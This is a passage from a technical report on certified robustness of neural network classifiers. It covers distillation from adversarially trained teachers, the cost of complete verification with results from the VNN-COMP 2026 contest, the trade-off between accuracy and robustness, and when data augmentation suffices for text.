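Adversarially trained networks tend to be more accurate than certifiably robust ones, but verifiers can rarely certify them. De Palma uses them as teachers in a technique called distillation. The student has the same architecture as its teacher and is trained with a mixed loss like that of MTL-IBP. An added term penalizes the squared difference between the outputs of the two networks' last hidden layers. Because an adversary can change the student's outputs at that layer, the penalty uses the same mixture of attacked values and interval bounds as the rest of the loss. De Palma reports significantly better trade-offs between accuracy and certified robustness, and the students are much easier to certify than their teachers.

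Melis and colleagues match the networks' final probabilities instead. Their method, AD-CERT, minimises

α × (loss at the interval bound) + (1 − α) × (difference between the teacher's probabilities on the original image and the student's on the attacked image)

Suppose the teacher gives a photograph a 70% probability of showing a cat and 25% of showing a dog. The student learns to stay close to those probabilities under attack, whereas ordinary adversarial training would push it towards 100% for "cat". Melis and colleagues compared the two kinds of distillation in the same set-up. Matching probabilities gave up to 5.40 points more certified accuracy than matching hidden layers, though typical gains may be smaller.

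### When checking becomes the bottleneck

Reducing the weight on the bound makes networks harder to verify. For the original MTL-IBP network at ε = 2/255, fast incomplete methods certified 51.4% of photographs, and a complete verifier raised this to 63.2%. In the study by Kaulen and colleagues, complete verification averaged 7 seconds per image for networks trained with intervals alone, 47 for MTL-IBP and 52 for SABR. Searching 300 combinations of MTL-IBP settings took 237 hours, while fully verifying ten of the resulting networks took 1,315. A limit of 100 seconds per image would have cut the verification time to 208 hours and left the front almost unchanged.

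Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the latest round of an annual contest between verifiers in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Kaulen contributed a benchmark based on six MTL-IBP networks. Before the contest, he ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, again with a limit of 1,000 seconds. The last column adds the share of unfinished checks to the certified share, giving an upper bound on robust accuracy.

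| Task | Network | Clean | Certified | Unfinished | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 35.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 30.2% |
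| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% | 32.4% |

At ε = 2/255, the wide network has lower certified accuracy but may be the more robust of the two, and the verifier is too slow to determine this. In all, 2,994 of 60,000 checks ran out of time. Kaulen concludes that complete verification is becoming a major bottleneck, because better training has limited practical value if verifiers can't establish the resulting guarantees with a reasonable amount of computation. Judging by his figures, this applies mainly to small changes to CIFAR-10 photographs, which account for about 70% of the unfinished checks. At 8/255, a perfect verifier would raise certified accuracy by less than 1.4 points.

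For the contest, Kaulen selected 60 checks, 18 of which had previously run out of time. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 38 of the 60, proving robustness in 27 and finding harmful changes in 11. The second-best program settled 33 and the third 20. Kaulen deliberately favoured hard cases, so α,β-CROWN's result doesn't indicate its success rate on ordinary images.

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. In another part of the contest, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 claims about an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The claims covered changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole image, but each fixed in advance which pixels could change, so the verifier did not have to cover every choice of k pixels. On two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each, the same program proved 123 of 200 claims. A competing verifier, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but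 it gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere. The transformer benchmark also leaves out most images with known harmful changes, so a false proof there could go unnoticed.

### Is the lost accuracy unavoidable?

A shift of two brightness steps doesn't change what a photograph shows, so a classifier that always gave the correct answer would be both accurate and robust. The task doesn't force a trade-off between the two. But training such a classifier might take more data than is available, as in Schmidt and colleagues' example, or more computation, as in Bubeck and colleagues' example.

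Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, even though it uses no bounds, which is some evidence that learning robustness reduces accuracy with any method. Loose verification can't explain much of the loss at 8/255 either. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained a network with the original MTL-IBP settings, an attack reduced its accuracy from 54.3% to 38.1%. No verifier could certify more than 38.1% for that network, and the original network already had a certified accuracy of 35.4%.

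The evidence that the bounds and training methods caused the loss of accuracy is stronger for small changes. At 2/255, the tuned SABR network has the same architecture as the 2021 interval network, but its clean accuracy is 15 points higher and its certified accuracy 11 points higher. Most of the earlier loss therefore came from the training method and its settings. The gains from distillation also support this conclusion, since the teacher and student have the same architecture.

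For larger changes, the evidence doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. All four methods reach about 35% certified accuracy at 8/255, but they all rely on intervals, so they may share a limit that other methods would not have. A rough comparison is possible on MNIST with SortNet, the Lipschitz design that sorts values in each layer. SortNet had a certified accuracy of 93.4% at ε = 0.3, slightly above the 93.1% that Kaulen and colleagues list for interval training in 2021. Tuned interval training now reaches 94.0%. Such similar results from two very different methods suggest a limit that isn't specific to intervals, though one easy task is weak evidence.

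Kaulen and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to other kinds of change. In text, Huang and colleagues' networks had only three to five points lower clean accuracy with certified training than with adversarial training.

### When augmentation is enough

Augmentation is a reasonable choice when the perturbation set is small, as it was for the short texts of Ivgi and Berant. Robustness is also easy to prove for such a small set, because the classifier can run on every version of the text. With a budget of one typing error, even the longest film-review sentence needs only 206 runs. This method is exact, works for any network design and requires no bounds during training.

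Augmentation also makes sense when nobody is choosing the worst change. If people make typing errors at random and the classifier fails on one in a thousand versions of a message, it misclassifies about one message in a thousand. This may be acceptable for sorting customer enquiries, but not for a spam filter, because a spammer who found the bad version could send it every time.

Adversarial training can be worth the extra training time on long texts when a model faces an adversary but doesn't need a proof of robustness. In Ivgi and Berant's tests on film reviews, it clearly outperformed data augmentation with random copies, but training took more than 20 times as long.
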